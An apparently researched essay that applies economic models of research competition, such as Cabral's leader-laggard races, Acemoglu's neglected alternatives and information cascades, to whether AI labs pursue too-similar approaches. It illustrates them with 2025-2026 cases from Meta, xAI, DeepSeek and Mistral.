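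Suppose nine scientists are working on a problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being right, B has a 30% chance, and they cannot both be right. The scientists who chose the right approach share credit worth 100 equally. If all nine choose A, each expects 6.7, and the first to move to B expects 30. They keep moving until six are on A and three on B, when each expects 10. If they cared only about being right, all nine would choose A.

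The result can still be inefficient. If one scientist is enough to find out whether an approach works, the other seven add nothing and would be more useful on other problems. Scientists seeking credit divide themselves among approaches according to each one's odds of success, regardless of how much an additional scientist would help.

Dasgupta and Maskin are more pessimistic about academics. They say the winner gets all the credit partly because it is often impossible to tell afterwards how far behind the losers were. They are pessimistic partly because their model has only two researchers. When more researchers share the credit, each gives up less by leaving the favourite approach. Having many AI labs should therefore help preserve variety, if those that succeed divide the prize fairly evenly.

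### One firm with many projects

The number of projects each firm runs also matters. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) argues that, for the same total number of projects, a few firms running many projects each will explore more widely than many firms running one each.

They distinguish between an approach, which is a theory about how to solve the problem, and an implementation, which is a particular attempt to use it. An approach may be a dead end, and an implementation can fail even if the approach is sound. In their example, approach A has a 50% chance of being viable and approach B has a 40% chance. Any attempt at a viable approach has a 50% chance of working, so an attempt at A succeeds 25% of the time and an attempt at B succeeds 20% of the time.

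The outcomes of two attempts at approach A have a correlation of one third, because both fail if A is a dead end. The chance that at least one project succeeds is 37.5% if both use A and 40% if one uses B. A firm running both projects wants at least one success, so it tries both approaches. A separate firm running the second project would choose the approach with the higher expected winnings for itself. If successful firms split a prize of 100, it expects 18.75 from A and 17.5 from B, so it chooses A, like the first firm.

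The difference is small here because the chances of success are close. It also shrinks when competition between two successful firms reduces their combined profit, as Arora and colleagues note, because separate firms then leave the favourite approach sooner.

They tested the argument on 49,866 early-stage drug projects that 3,845 firms started between 1996 and 2023. They counted the biological target that a drug is meant to act on as its approach. For each class of treatment in each year, they compared the diversity of targets with the average number of projects per firm.

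Alzheimer's disease is the main illustration. Between 1998 and 2008, 39% of Alzheimer's projects followed the theory that a protein called beta-amyloid causes the disease. Three drugs based on it won approval in the United States, but their benefits are very modest. In 2007 and 2008, eight of the 18 firms (44%) that started a single Alzheimer's project chose beta-amyloid. Pfizer started six projects and chose it for two (33%). These numbers are too small to prove much, since one more beta-amyloid project among Pfizer's six would have raised its share to 50%.

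The full data provide better evidence. Arora and colleagues report in a conference abstract that one more project per firm goes with a rise in diversity of 0.76 standard deviations. The working paper's abstract gives a figure of more than three standard deviations, but its regressions support the lower one. One more project per firm is an unusually large change, because the average firm in a market started only 1.2 projects and the standard deviation was 0.37. An increase of one standard deviation in projects per firm goes with a rise in diversity of about 0.28 standard deviations.

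More diverse markets were also more likely to have at least one project reach human trials, by about 26 percentage points for each standard deviation of diversity, according to the working paper's abstract. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect. Their best argument rests on the combination of results. Where firms ran more projects, the average project was less likely to succeed, which is hard to explain if those markets simply had better opportunities. But the difference in success rates disappeared when they controlled for the discovery of new targets, in a much smaller sample.

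The finding also doesn't simply reflect company size, since publicly listed firms started only one project in a market 63% of the time, slightly more often than private firms. Firms with a single project tested a target that nobody had tried before in that class of treatment in 55% of their projects, compared with 46% for firms with several. In Fuqua School of Business' *The Case for Betting on Long Shots*, Arora describes the two kinds of firm as complements, with single-project firms introducing new ideas and the others investigating neglected ones more thoroughly.

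### Few labs or many

Arora and colleagues seem to contradict Letina, who finds that a merger reduces variety, because they hold the number of projects constant and he lets it change. In the earlier example, the two firms ran ten projects between them but tried only seven approaches, because they duplicated three. The merged firm ran four projects. If it had still run ten, it would have tried all ten approaches, at a higher total cost. A merger between AI labs would therefore reduce variety if the merged lab cancelled enough projects, but could increase it if the lab moved people and computing power from duplicate projects to new ones.

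A merged lab is more likely to increase variety if money is tight. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) adds limited budgets and expensive borrowing to Letina's model. Two firms that research jointly can stop duplicating projects and spend the savings on approaches that neither could afford before. This can increase variety if outside funding is expensive enough. If money is easy to raise and the firms compete strongly, joint research reduces variety, because neither firm can use an innovation to get ahead of the other.

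Investors have been willing to fund loss-making AI labs, which suggests that the labs have not been short of money. Brunner and colleagues also find that in many cases joint research has the same benefits for innovation as a merger, while the firms continue to compete for customers.

Mergers may have a different effect on which problems labs work on. In the model by Moraga-González and colleagues, firms divide a fixed research budget between two innovations, one more profitable than the other. Each firm spends too much on the more profitable one, partly because it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances of winning it. Merged firms take account of the harm they do to each other and move some of their spending to the less profitable innovation. This benefits consumers if firms capture a larger share of the social value of the more profitable innovation than of the less profitable one. The model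 supports having fewer labs when rivals crowd into the same lucrative product, but it does not show that fewer labs would try more ways of building that product.

The drug data's implications for AI depend on what counts as a project. A frontier lab can test many ideas on small models at the same time, so it has good reason to vary them. If it can afford only one very large training run, it is like a firm with a single project and will probably choose the method it thinks most likely to work. A few large labs could therefore produce plenty of variety in early research but very little in the most expensive runs.

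## The case that similarity depends on who is ahead

The two firms in Dasgupta and Maskin's model start level, but AI labs usually don't, and a lab that is behind may want to do different research from the leader. Economists have studied this as a race over many rounds, in which the leader tries to keep its lead and the laggard tries to catch up. Each lab chooses how risky its project is (the variance) and how closely the result will track its rival's (the covariance).

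### Why laggards gamble

In a hypothetical race with one round left, the leader is 2 points ahead. Each lab can run a safe project or a risky one. Both add the same number of points on average, but the standard deviation is 1 point for a safe project and 3 points for a risky one. The results are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Leader's project | Laggard's project | Chance that the laggard wins |
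|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 8% |
| Safe | Risky | 26% |
| Risky | Safe | 26% |
| Risky | Risky | 32% |

The laggard does better with the risky project and the leader with the safe one, whatever the other chooses. A laggard that chooses the safe project will almost certainly lose, so a bad result from the risky one leaves it little worse off.

In *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) extended this reasoning to a race that never ends and found conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In *Go for broke or play it safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2007) studied a contest in which the players' choices affect how uncertain their progress is but not its average speed. Patient players play it safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both gamble when neither is far ahead. In an earlier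 version, *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson (2004) added that a dominant player then emerges quickly.

Two close rivals might both want to do bold research if competition between them was eroding their profits, because whichever pulled ahead would gain more than the other lost. OpenAI and Anthropic may be in that position, given their price war. If so, the theory predicts bold research from both of them, not only from the labs behind them.

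Other models give similar results for laggards. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader invests more, while the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that take the same effort on average. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* recommends risk in a weak position and caution in a strong one, although an intermediate level of risk is sometimes best.

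A follower can also give up. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that isn't far behind stays in the contest because a risky move might let it catch up. If the risky move becomes nearly as predictable as the ordinary one, it no longer offers that chance, and even a tiny lead makes the follower quit.

### Why leaders copy

A leader can also protect its lead by doing the same research as the laggard. If the two labs' results have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the change in the gap between them is

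σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

The laggard is more likely to overtake the leader when the difference between their results can vary more. When both labs in the example run risky projects, the laggard wins 32% of the time if their results are independent, but only 15% if the results have a correlation of 0.8. It wins 26% of the time if the leader runs an unrelated safe project instead. The leader is therefore more likely to stay ahead by copying the laggard's risky project than by running a safe one.

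*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models this choice with two labs that have equal, fixed research budgets. In each round, both labs choose path A or path B at the same time, and a lab that succeeds moves up one step in quality. Labs on the same path succeed or fail together, so the gap between them stays the same. If they choose different paths, their results are independent.

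Cabral gives the example of two labs choosing which ceramic to try in a superconductor. A given ceramic either works or doesn't, regardless of which lab tests it.

Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.45. If the leader is on A and the laggard on B, the leader pulls further ahead with probability 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 and loses ground with probability 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. The rest of the time, the gap doesn't change.

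These odds favour the leader, but it may still prefer to be on the same path as the laggard. In the model, each lab's earnings in a round depend only on the gap between the two labs, and the leader earns the maximum once its lead is big enough. Gaining another step then brings it no extra income now and only makes it less likely to lose its position later, while losing a step brings that loss closer. The leader therefore has more to lose than to gain from a one-step change. The reverse is true for the laggard, because the two labs' earnings always add up to the same total.

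For example, suppose gaining a further step raises the leader's payoff by 5 and losing one lowers it by 10. With the leader on A and the laggard on B, the leader's expected payoff is 0.225 × 10 − 0.275 × 5, or about 0.9, lower than if both were on the same path. The laggard's is higher by the same amount. So the leader tries to match the laggard's path, while the laggard tries to avoid the leader's. Each needs to be unpredictable, because the other would take advantage of a choice it could predict.

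If the two paths were equally good, each lab would choose between them at random, with a 50% chance of each. Because A is slightly better here, the leader chooses it 65% of the time. A laggard that wants to differ from the leader must then favor B, so it chooses A only 35% of the time. It accepts worse odds of success to be less correlated with the leader.

Cabral proves that, when the lead is large and A is only slightly better than B, the gap widens on average. This happens even though the labs in the model spend the same amount, whereas economists usually attribute growing leads to the leader's greater effort. The effect can be small. In the example, the gap grows in 14.4% of rounds and shrinks in 12.9%. At those rates, the gap would take nearly 70 rounds on average to grow by one step.

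Cabral doesn't compare the result with the social optimum, but the example allows a rough comparison. A planner who needed one success per round would always put the labs on different paths, giving a 72.5% chance that at least one succeeds. The competing labs choose different paths only 54.5% of the time, which lowers that chance to 61%. If they were equals splitting a prize, as in the earlier two-approach example, one of them would move to path B and stay there, since its 45% chance of success would be high enough. A leader that keeps trying to match the laggard can reduce variety, even though the laggard is trying to be different.

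### When the prediction fails

The result doesn't hold if one path is much better than the other, because both labs then take the better one. In the example, the laggard never uses B if B's chance of success is below one third. A more desperate laggard will accept worse odds. If gaining a step helped it four times as much as losing one hurt it, B would need only a 20% chance of success, and if gaining a step helped nine times as much, B would need only 10%.

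Cabral also calls the assumption of two players "quite important" and compares research to sailing. When two boats race, the leading boat covers the other by copying its course, so both get the same wind. With more boats, the best strategy is much more complicated because the leader can't follow all of them, and Cabral suspects the same is true of research. A leading AI lab has several serious rivals. It might copy only the nearest one, which would leave the others freer to pursue strategies different from the leader's.

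Cabral conjectures that the leader's advantage grows if it sees the laggard's choice before making its own, and that the laggard benefits if it sees the leader's choice first. The leader can more easily copy a laggard that publishes its methods, and the laggard has more trouble avoiding the leader's methods if the leader keeps them secret.

The gap may shrink if the lead is small, the labs care little about the future, and each extra step ahead brings a larger gain than the last. The prediction may reverse if results are more closely correlated among labs that share the weaker path than among labs that share the better one.

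### What labs did when they fell behind

Meta is the best test of whether similarity depends on who is ahead, because it fell clearly behind and then changed course. According to Japan Today's *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026), the weak showing of Meta's Llama 4 models prompted Mark Zuckerberg to overhaul the AI team. Yann LeCun, Meta's research head and a well-known sceptic of large language models, left. Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new unit and recruited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

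The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes how the new team rebuilt Meta's pretraining, changing the architecture, optimisation and data selection. The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 52 on an index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only three other models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier.

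Meta then scaled up the same method. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a model built on Muse Spark through both pretraining and reinforcement learning, with a larger base model and a gigawatt-scale data centre. Meta calls its approach "predictable, rigorous scaling", which suggests a low-risk strategy. In November, Meta also competed on price. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) claims that Muse Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, though Meta estimated its own model's costs.

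Meta had differed most clearly from the leaders in its openness. It had let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, the numbers produced by training that a user needs to run a model independently. Muse Spark was Meta's first AI model without open weights, although Wang said the company planned to release future versions openly. Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* reported in July that Meta was expected to eventually replace Llama with the Muse family. After falling behind, Meta became more like the leaders in its staff, its scale and its approach to openness.

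xAI, Elon Musk's lab, is a less clear case. In June 2026, Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reported that Grok 4 ranked below models from more than ten competitors. The lab had also repeatedly delayed Grok 5, which Musk expected to be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin. Its next release, in July, was Grok 4.5, and the company sold it largely on speed and price. CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* gives a price of $6 per million output tokens, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Is Closing In On Anthropic's AI Capabilities*, Musk describes Grok 4.5 as roughly comparable to the slightly older Opus 4.7, but that is the company's own assessment.

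xAI also found another source of income. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and in the third quarter SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion. Most of this came from renting computing capacity to developers such as Anthropic and Google, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. AI also took $16.4 billion of the company's $19.6 billion in capital spending that quarter. This is a large financial risk, but not necessarily a bet on unusual research, since SpaceX can rent its computers to whichever lab is winning. It also makes catching up less valuable, because SpaceX might lose some of its rental income if Grok took Anthropic's customers.

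DeepSeek differs from the American leaders mainly in price and openness. In January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) said its R1 model performed on par with OpenAI's o1, which was trained similarly. Its October 2026 model, V4.1-Flash-1017, costs at most $1.19 per million output tokens, compared with $20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Claude Opus 5, according to *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The article also reports that DeepSeek improved the model by reinforcement learning based on self-feedback. That may change how DeepSeek grades the model's work, but it is still reinforcement learning on a pretrained model.

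Some of DeepSeek's differences may come from necessity. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports a five-hour outage that some experts attributed to a shortage of computing resources. A lab with too few chips has good reason to develop efficient models whether or not it wants to be different. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) describes DeepSeek adding staff, computing capacity and funding as it tried to regain ground on domestic rivals, which suggests it would like to work at a larger scale.

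Mistral, the leading French lab, has also competed by publishing the weights of many of its models. It has still kept to the shared recipe, and in 2025 it used reinforcement learning to train its first reasoning model, Magistral.

### How well the theory fits

All four labs tried to catch up using the shared recipe. Several differ from the leaders in price or openness, but those differences do little to reduce the correlation in their research. If larger models and more reinforcement learning stopped producing improvements, a cheap or downloadable model trained that way would probably stop improving too. The companies publicly betting on other methods are mostly new research labs rather than established ones that fell behind.

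Cabral's model allows for lagging labs to follow the leaders if the alternatives are much worse, so the labs' behaviour doesn't refute it. But their behaviour does count against the simpler claim that falling behind makes a lab's research more unusual. Meta is the strongest evidence, because we can look at the same company before and after it fell behind, and it moved towards the leaders.

The model leaves out one likely reason, which is that catching up is easier than leading. Suppose the leader has a 50% chance of making its next advance, while a laggard has an 80% chance of repeating one the leader has already made. If the results are independent, the laggard gains ground 40% of the time and loses it 10% of the time. If it tried path B instead, with a 45% chance of success, it would gain ground 22.5% of the time and lose it 27.5% of the time. A laggard in this position should copy the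 leader until it has nearly caught up. This would also explain how Meta narrowed the gap so quickly, even though Cabral's model predicts that gaps tend to widen.

Released models are limited evidence, because a lab can explore unusual methods internally and still sell a conventional model. Research budgets would be a better test. The theory would be weaker if a lab that was behind put nearly all its money into the leader's method despite thinking another was almost as promising. It would also be weaker if the leaders moved first to riskier, unproven methods while the laggards stayed with the proven one.

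The prediction about leaders needs a separate test. If a laggard began to get good results from a different method, a leader should adopt it quickly, even if the leader thought its own method was slightly better. DeepSeek's open models make such copying easy. A leader that could easily copy the method but ignored it, and let a close rival pursue it alone, would be doing the opposite of what Cabral predicts.

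## The case that markets neglect alternatives to the dominant technology

In the models described so far, competing approaches would pay off at about the same time. An alternative to the dominant technology may pay off only later, once customers want it or the right equipment exists. Companies may therefore neglect it even if everyone expects it to take over eventually. Economists have also argued that firms crowd into the most rewarding problems, and that early popularity can entrench a technology that isn't the best.

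### Why research that pays later attracts too little work

Acemoglu (2010) gives the example of cars in *Diversity and Technological Progress*. Until the 2000s, almost all research on vehicles went into petrol engines, although many people recognised that alternatives would have a large market later. An engineer who improved a petrol engine could sell the improvement at once, but a better electric motor had no market until customers wanted electric cars, and by then somebody else would probably have improved on it.

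Patents don't solve this, because an inventor who improves enough on an earlier invention owes the earlier inventor nothing. Acemoglu notes that rewarding every contribution would require laser companies to pay royalties to Heisenberg, Einstein and Bohr.

His simplest model has two periods and a scientist who divides their time between the current technology and an alternative. Suppose an improvement to either technology earns 100 in any period in which the scientist can sell it. The alternative has a 50% chance of replacing the current technology in the second period, and there is an 80% chance that someone builds a better version of the improvement before then. An improvement to the current technology therefore earns the scientist 100 in the first period and an expected 10 in the second, while an improvement to the alternative earns only the expected 10.

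Society still benefits when someone else builds the better version. If that version is worth 120, the scientist's success is worth 158 to society with the current technology and 58 with the alternative. A planner would therefore value the current technology less than three times as much as the alternative, while the scientist values it 11 times as much.

The next table shows how much time each would spend on the alternative if the chance of success rose with the square root of that time.

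| Chance that someone builds a better version | Scientist's time on the alternative | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 11.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 12.3% |

When other people make progress faster, the scientist spends less time on the alternative, even though a planner would want more time spent on it. AI labs often overtake each other within months, so a lab has little reason to perfect a method that customers won't use for years. The gap between what the scientist does and what a planner would want would be smaller if others could build the better version without the scientist's work, but Acemoglu assumes in this example that they can't.

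A lab can reduce the problem by keeping its method secret until the method is profitable, but a rival may still find a better one independently. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions about how models could learn as efficiently as people, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

Acemoglu's full model covers many products, each with a current technology and an alternative. From time to time, the market for a product switches to the alternative. Left to themselves, all the scientists work on current technologies. Moving a few of them to the alternatives raises long-run growth only if

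α > η/(ζγ),

where α is how often the market switches, η is how often scientists improve the current technology, ζ is how much easier the alternative is to improve, and γ is the quality of a neglected alternative as a fraction of the current technology's.

This condition is hard to meet. Acemoglu assumes that ζγ is at most 1, so the market must switch technologies more often than scientists improve the current one. For some values, moving a larger group of scientists helps even if switches are somewhat rarer. But AI labs improve their models every few months, and the transformer has been around since 2017. If a switch means replacing the transformer, AI is far from meeting the condition. It comes closer if smaller changes count, such as the recent shift from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning.

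The model also assumes that something outside the industry, such as a rise in oil prices, causes the switch. But nobody would switch to a new AI architecture until researchers had made it good enough, so neglect could prevent the switch altogether.

### Researchers who don't follow the money

Acemoglu argues that researchers who choose their work for reasons other than profit partly correct the market's neglect. In the example above, a scientist who is certain that the alternative will take over spends 3.8% of their time on it instead of 0.8%. Certainty has a limited effect because the scientist still expects someone to build a better version first. A scientist who enjoys the work enough to value a success at 40 instead of 10 spends nearly 12%, about what the planner would choose.

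Acemoglu proves a similar result for scientists with different abilities. When their talents vary more, more of them switch to alternatives, and growth rises if those who switch are only slightly better suited to the alternative. If their talents varied much more, almost half of all scientists could switch, which wouldn't necessarily raise growth.

If these researchers work for a company, their employer will want them to improve the current technology. Acemoglu sees this as a possible justification for universities and independent non-profit laboratories. In AI, a founder with unusual beliefs and patient investors could play a similar role, and several critics of the shared recipe are trying to do so.

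### Crowding into the best problems

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) studies which problems researchers choose, a question Dasgupta and Maskin leave aside. In its model, the number of researchers is fixed, and a solution earns its inventors exactly what it is worth to society. Researchers still crowd into the most rewarding problems, because each new arrival takes part of the expected prize from those already there.

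Suppose 25 researchers can work on a hot problem worth 100 or on several ordinary problems worth 25 each. Each researcher adds 20 percentage points to the chance of solving a problem until five are working on it, and further researchers add nothing. Everyone working on a problem is equally likely to win the prize.

A researcher on an uncrowded ordinary problem expects to earn 5. Each researcher on the hot problem expects to earn more than that until 20 people are working on it, so 20 people join. The last 15 do not raise the chance of a solution, so all of their expected earnings come at the expense of the first five.

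| | On the hot problem | On ordinary problems | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 20 | 5 | 125 |
| Planner | 5 | 20 | 200 |
| Nobody tries the hot problem | 0 | 25 | 125 |

Competition produces no more value here than if the hot problem had never existed. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove the same result for a model in which new problems keep arriving and switching between them is costly. The total value of research under competition then equals what it would be if every problem researchers worked on were only as valuable as the least valuable one anyone attempts.

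Researchers also solve the best problems too soon. In another of Hopenhayn and Squintani's examples, two researchers have two rounds to work on problems worth 3 and 1. In each round, a researcher working alone on a problem has a 37.5% chance of solving it, and two competing on the same problem have a 50% chance between them. With only one round, the expected value to society would be the same whether they both tried the better problem or took one each. With two rounds, they should split up at first, because they can try any unsolved problem in the second. That gives an expected total of 2.55, against 2.50 if both start on the better problem. But if one starts on the better problem, the second researcher expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from starting on the lesser problem, so they both start on the better one.

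The loss in that example is only about 2%, but Hopenhayn and Squintani's rough calculation for the model with new problems gives a much larger one. Using estimates of patent values, they find that competition achieves about 28% of the best possible value at one level of moving costs, and 17% as those costs approach zero. These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. In their model with a fixed set of problems, competition is efficient if there are no moving costs and each extra researcher helps as much as the last, because everyone should then work on the best remaining problem.

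A problem can also be hot because it is easy to solve, so firms in the model crowd into easy problems too. AI coding is a plausible example, since businesses pay well for it and tests can check many of the answers. The labs might put too many people on coding and too few on less profitable uses, even if they all work on coding in different ways. But better coding models could speed up other research. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that solving one good problem may reveal others, which would reduce the loss from solving it early.

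### How early adoption can lock in a technology

In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur described how a technology can win because people happened to adopt it first. In his model, each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because engineers learn how to improve it. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose whichever is better for them at that moment.

Suppose half of adopters prefer technology A by 5 points, half prefer technology B by 5 points, and each adoption makes the chosen technology 1 point better. Once A is more than five adoptions ahead, people who prefer B also choose A, and B never catches up. Which technology gets ahead depends on who happens to adopt early.

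The technology that wins can be worse for nearly everyone. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 point with each adoption, while B starts at 6 and would gain 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After ten adoptions, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 36 after the same number. Each person made the best choice for themselves and ignored the benefit to later adopters. Acemoglu considers this problem closely related to the neglect in his own model, although in Arthur's model the market may never switch.

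Lock-in is harder to show in practice than in theory. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, and in 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for a better rival layout was weak. If an alternative is clearly better in the long run, a company that can profit from it has reason to pay for its early losses. The case for lock-in in AI is therefore strongest for methods that are expensive to develop, hard for one company to own and difficult to judge at a small scale.

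### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a similar argument about AI in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks themselves were once a neglected alternative. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, but according to Transformer, the field had largely turned to hand-coded rules by 1971. In The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), Hooker says that deep neural networks didn't work for three decades, until a "lucky collision" with graphics chips (GPUs) in 2012. AlexNet, Sutskever's image-recognition network from that year, needed only two GPUs.

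Transformers have also been lucky in their hardware. They process many words in parallel, which suits GPUs, and chip companies have since designed their products with transformers in mind. A report by the scientific society AAAI (2025) describes AI research as increasingly tied to such hardware. A new architecture that needed 20% less computation than a transformer would still look worse if it used the chips only half as efficiently, because training it would take 60% longer.

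Existing software and skills make it more expensive for a lab to switch from transformers. Engineers have spent years writing fast code for them, and researchers know from experience how to rescue a failing training run. A lab with a new architecture has to repeat much of that work, and if it publishes the results, its rivals can use them for free. Benchmarks could also discourage switching, because a test of written answers favours models trained on text and might not measure progress in a system that learns from video or physical movement.

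Hardware may be easier to change than this suggests. When The Indian Express asked whether data centres could be refitted for a different kind of AI, Hooker called it a risk, but not one that should deter people from building data centres. She said owners constantly refit them for each new generation of Nvidia chips. But if each new generation is designed around transformers, refitting will not help the alternatives much.

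### What the critics say about scaling

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", and he thinks the field is now returning to research. He told Patel that pretraining will run out of data and that he doesn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His main concern is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified within days that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing.

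LeCun objects to language models in particular. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving Meta. As Transformer explains, he wants models that compress what they observe into an abstract summary and predict that, instead of predicting every word or pixel. A robot using one of these models moved objects it had never seen before. His plan includes world models, which learn how actions change the world, but frontier labs haven't ignored them. Google DeepMind announced plans for large world models at the start of 2025.

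Hooker's view of scaling has developed since her 2020 essay. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) describes the question of whether bigger is always better as a decades-old debate. In February 2026 she told The Indian Express that "just making the model bigger is done" and that the transformer architecture was dead. She still sees promise in reinforcement learning and in using more computing power when a model answers, both part of the shared recipe. She said pretraining might still bring some gains, but she didn't expect anyone to quadruple the size of their model in the next year.

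*The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), a blog post about another of Hooker's essays, cites small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). These comparisons are good evidence that size isn't everything, and they show the value of better data and training. But all four models are transformers, so the comparisons don't show that the labs have neglected a better architecture.

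The critics favor different replacements, and each runs a company that would benefit if they were right. Still, their willingness to leave successful labs suggests that they believe what they say. Their statements support more research into alternatives, but don't show how much more is needed or that scaling has stopped being worth the money.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

Many academics share the critics' doubts. AAAI surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025 and received 475 responses. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses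 that the report's expert panel saw in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory of particular events.

The respondents weren't a random sample of people building frontier models. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, and about a fifth were students. Many also favoured older methods. On a question about reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed to reach human level would have to be symbolic, using explicit rules and logic. AAAI says only a little over 55% of respondents chose to answer the reasoning questions. If the scaling question was optional too, the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people.

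The survey's phrase "current AI approaches" also covers more than language models, and respondents may have disagreed about whether "scaling up" included new forms of reinforcement learning. A respondent could doubt that scaling will lead to general intelligence and still think it the best use of next year's budget. The survey is fair evidence that many researchers expected something new to be necessary, but it included no question about whether an extra dollar would achieve more if spent on an alternative, and the argument about neglect depends on that.

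### How promising an alternative has to be

Neglecting an alternative is wasteful only if it was promising enough when people made the choice. The table below uses Acemoglu's two-period example, again with an 80% chance that someone builds a better version. The last row is for an alternative that would be worth ten times as much as the current technology.

| Chance that the alternative takes over | Value compared with the current technology | Scientist's time on it | Planner's choice |
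|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 0.8% | 11.9% |
| 20% | Equal | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 5% | Equal | Less than 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | Ten times | 0.7% | 7.1% |

If an alternative has a 5% chance of taking over and would be no better than transformers, even a planner would almost ignore it. If it might be ten times as valuable, it deserves about ten times the attention it would get. People who think that current methods can't reach human-level AI probably have such a valuable alternative in mind, while people who expect scaling to get there have less reason to pay for a replacement.

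The eventual success of neural networks does not by itself show that the field was wrong to neglect them. Sutskever says that researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas, but their computers were so small that their demonstrations convinced nobody. A planner at the time might have kept some people working on neural networks without moving most of the field to them. To show that the neglect was harmful, a historian would need to find work that was feasible on the computers of the day and would have led to the breakthrough sooner.

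Researchers could test today's alternatives to the transformer by training each one and a transformer on the same data, with the same computing budget, at several sizes. They should also measure how efficiently each design uses the chips, to distinguish a weak idea from one poorly suited to the hardware. The case for neglect would be stronger if an alternative improved faster with size but its developers still struggled to get funding, and weaker if it fell further behind at each larger size even after engineers had written good software for it.

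The most direct evidence of Acemoglu's mechanism would be records showing that a lab thought a method promising but rejected it because it expected a rival to overtake the work before it earned anything. Rejecting a method because it seemed likely to fail would not be evidence of the mechanism, since a planner might reject it too.

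## The case that labs copy each other for lack of information

Most of the models so far assume that labs agree on how promising each approach is. In practice, each lab has private evidence from its own experiments and sees only part of what its rivals have learned. It may copy a rival because it suspects the rival knows something it doesn't, even when its own evidence favours a different approach. Labs can converge this way even if similarity brings no reward, and they may converge on the worse approach.

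### How a cascade starts

An information cascade is a run of identical choices in which each person copies the earlier choices and ignores their own private evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another between two options.

Suppose labs choose one after another between approaches A and B. Only one approach is right, and at first each is equally likely to be. Each lab runs a private experiment that points to the right approach 70% of the time. It can see which approaches earlier labs chose, but not their experimental results.

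1. The first lab has only its own experiment to go on, so it follows the result.
2. The second lab can work out the first lab's result from its choice. If its own result agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out and it flips a coin.
3. If the first two labs both chose A, the third chooses A whatever its own experiment found. The two choices make A 75% likely to be right, and a contrary experiment lowers that only to 57%. If the first two labs chose differently, the third is in the same position as the first.

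If the third lab would have chosen A regardless of its own evidence, its choice gives the fourth lab no new information. The fourth lab therefore faces the same decision as the third, and so does every lab after it.

After two labs have chosen, there is a 59.5% chance of a cascade on the right approach and a 19.5% chance of a cascade on the wrong one. The remaining 21% of the time, the next two labs start again with the same odds. Later labs that copy are therefore right 75% of the time, little better than the 70% they would manage by trusting their own experiments. If eleven labs pooled their results and went with the majority, they would be right 92% of the time.

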